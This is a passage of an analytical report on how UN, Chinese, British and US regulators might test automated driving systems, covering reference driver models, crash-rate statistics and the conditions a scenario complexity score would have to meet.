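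The rule is still at the pre-rule stage. NHTSA scheduled an initial request for public comment for October 2026 and hopes to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency is separately updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, roadworks and emergency responders. Comments on the guidance are open until 31 July 2027.

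Certainty will be difficult to achieve in tests that involve people. Suppose a car must respond correctly to a pedestrian's gesture in ten runs out of ten. A car that responds correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of passing:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The same car could pass in one laboratory and fail in another, even if both ran the test properly. A mechanical figure that makes the same gesture every time would reduce the variation, but a developer could then train the car to recognise that figure's gesture instead of the many ways people wave.

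### One wave under four sets of rules

A car slows for a pedestrian at the kerb, who seems to wave it through. Misreading the wave could be dangerous if the pedestrian was greeting a friend and then steps out. Based on how each regulatory system works, a company might have to offer the following evidence that its ADS can handle this situation.

| Rules | Evidence that could count | What remains open |
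|---|---|---|
| UN | A safety case with simulated, track and road encounters, compared with what a competent driver would do | How many encounters are enough |
| China | A safety case, with the ADS subject to confirmation tests | Whether those tests include a wave |
| Britain | Evidence that the ADS responds as a careful and competent driver would | How the principles will treat informal signals |
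| US, today | No federal proof in advance | Whether anyone would report a failure that didn't cause a crash |
| US, planned | A pass in a repeatable test | Whether responding to a wave will be one of the competencies |

The UN approach allows the most varied evidence, which suits an informal signal with more than one acceptable response. The planned US approach would produce a clearer result but might test only a few standard gestures. Neither is obviously better for this scene. A regulator could combine them by requiring a simple, fixed test for the most common gestures and a safety case for the rest.

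The UN requires test environments to be credible, so an authority has grounds to reject a simulation of this scene in which the pedestrian only repeats recorded movements, even if it accepts the same simulator for testing emergency braking.

A car that ignores every wave and waits for the pedestrian to leave might satisfy all these rules, because the human standards are mainly about safety. It would rarely hit anyone, but it would hold up traffic and confuse the pedestrian, which some participants in the British study would have counted as poor driving. If regulators want an ADS to understand people and not only avoid them, they need to require it explicitly.

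### Turning a good driver into a number

Testers can't apply a phrase such as "competent and careful" until someone specifies what such a driver would do. Britain's proposed wording for the UN guidance allows different approaches, and GlobalAutoRegs lists two of them. Manufacturers could compare the ADS with a reference driver or check it against a set of behaviours, such as leaving enough room when passing a cyclist.

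A reference driver is a simple computer model of a human driver. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated driving on motorways, includes two, which cover three types of event. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that these models separate preventable crashes, which an ADS must avoid, from unpreventable ones.

Suppose the model driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². A slower car cuts in, and the gap is closing at 10 m/s. The distance the model driver needs is

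10 × 1 + 10² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 17.1 metres

If the car cuts in 20 metres ahead, the crash is preventable and the ADS must avoid it. If the car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the crash is unpreventable and the ADS wouldn't fail for hitting it. But if the model driver reacts 0.3 seconds faster, in 0.7 seconds, the required distance falls to 14.1 metres. The crash at 15 metres then becomes preventable, and the same ADS would fail for hitting the car.

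That sensitivity is acceptable if the reaction time reflects how competent drivers behave. Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, object that existing reference models handle only one to three road users and ignore comfort and efficiency. They also cite two studies as evidence that the models are inaccurate and suit only some ODDs. Zhang and Wang worked on one of these studies, so only the other is independent support. A model that only reacts and brakes also can't show how a good driver in town responds to a hand wave.

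Regulators could instead compare crash rates, which reflect everything that happens on real roads, as the insurance institute did for Waymo's robotaxis. However, the legal standard is a careful driver, and most crash statistics cover all drivers. If drivers in general have four crashes per million miles and careful drivers have two, an ADS that has three is 25% below the average rate but 50% above the legal standard. To calculate careful drivers' crash rate, researchers also need to know their mileage, which crash records don't show.

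The comparison is unreliable at first because crash counts vary by chance. An ADS that averages three crashes per million miles has a 42% chance of having two or fewer in its first million miles, and so appearing to meet the standard. Over ten million miles, its chance of appearing to meet the standard, by having 20 or fewer, is about 4%. Crash rates are therefore much better for checking an ADS after launch than for deciding whether to allow it on the road.

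Zhang, Wang and Shum propose a third option, a "driver foundation model", which would be a large AI model that could estimate how people would drive in a given scene. It would learn mainly from drone recordings. By January 2026 the researchers had recordings of more than 7.5 million vehicle and pedestrian paths. Developers could use the model to generate a reference path or the range of speeds that people choose, then check whether their ADS falls within, for example, the 5th to 95th percentiles. The model would also indicate which features of a scene influenced the drivers.

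Such a model could cover many more situations than a formula for reaction and braking. But the paper sets out a plan and reports no trained model or test results, so regulators can't yet judge the model's accuracy.

The proposal has two deeper problems. First, it would describe how people actually drive, which includes speeding and driving too close. Suppose half of drivers pass a stopped school bus at under 30 km/h and the slowest 5% at under 15 km/h. These data don't show which speed is careful and competent. Someone has to choose the standard, and the British participants' answers ranged from the average driver to the top 5%.

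Second, the drones record position, speed and heading, but miss most of the communication between drivers and pedestrians. The researchers hope the model will identify cues such as a distant pedestrian's posture, but their description of the processed data doesn't mention posture, gaze or gestures. The model might learn that drivers often continue past a pedestrian at the kerb, but not that the pedestrian had waved them on. An ADS that copied this behaviour could drive past people who hadn't waved it on.

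### What a complexity measure would need

None of the four sets of rules appears to require a scenario complexity score. The aims in section 2 of Britain's Act concern safety, and NHTSA's plan concerns competencies and tests. NHTSA's summary of the UN rules and the published accounts of China's standard do not mention complexity either. They could have left out a passing reference in an annex, but would probably have included a compulsory score because it would be a major obligation for manufacturers.

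A company might still use a measure of scenario complexity in its safety case to show that its tests included demanding scenes, or an authority reviewing the case might use it to choose confirmatory tests. The measure would then affect a legal decision, so it would have to meet stricter conditions than a research tool.

A complexity score would need a fixed definition, with published inputs, weights and scales and a version number. The meaning of "road user", for example, can change. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that in May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the UN definition of the term, and that other experts questioned whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. If a complexity score counts road users, adding animals would raise the score of a country lane full of sheep, although the scene itself had not changed. An approval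 should therefore state which version of the score the company used.

The score must also be repeatable. Suppose an authority requires extra tests for every scenario that scores 0.6 or more, and laboratories' scores for the same scenario vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a scenario's true score is 0.58, each laboratory has about a 34% chance of reporting 0.6 or more, and two laboratories would disagree about whether it needs extra tests about 45% of the time. The authority could reduce these disagreements by supplying the scoring software and reference scenarios with known scores.

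The evidence an authority needs to validate the score depends on how it uses the score. If it uses the score to choose tests, it needs evidence that systems not used to develop the measure fail more often in higher-scoring scenarios. Setting the human standard requires evidence about careful and competent drivers, and neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

An authority should be especially wary of setting a lower pass mark for busy streets. People do miss more there, but in the experiment by Kondyli and colleagues, drivers on the busiest street slowed down and largely kept noticing the changes that mattered to their driving. A careful driver adapts to complexity, so an ADS that keeps its speed and hits someone shouldn't pass just because the scene was complex.

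Finally, the authority needs independent access to the data. If a company calculates complexity from what its own software detects, a perception system that misses more pedestrians could make scenes appear easier. Someone outside the company must therefore be able to label a sample of the original recordings and recalculate the scores.

The UN rules already require vehicles to store safety-relevant data, but those records may not be detailed enough to calculate a complexity score. A score might need the positions of everyone nearby, or video that shows where they were looking, which raises questions about privacy and trade secrets. A UN task force on exchanging information about scenarios will hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and could agree on what regulators may see and share. This is especially important for countries that have to accept one another's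 approvals, because they can't check another authority's scores without the recordings.
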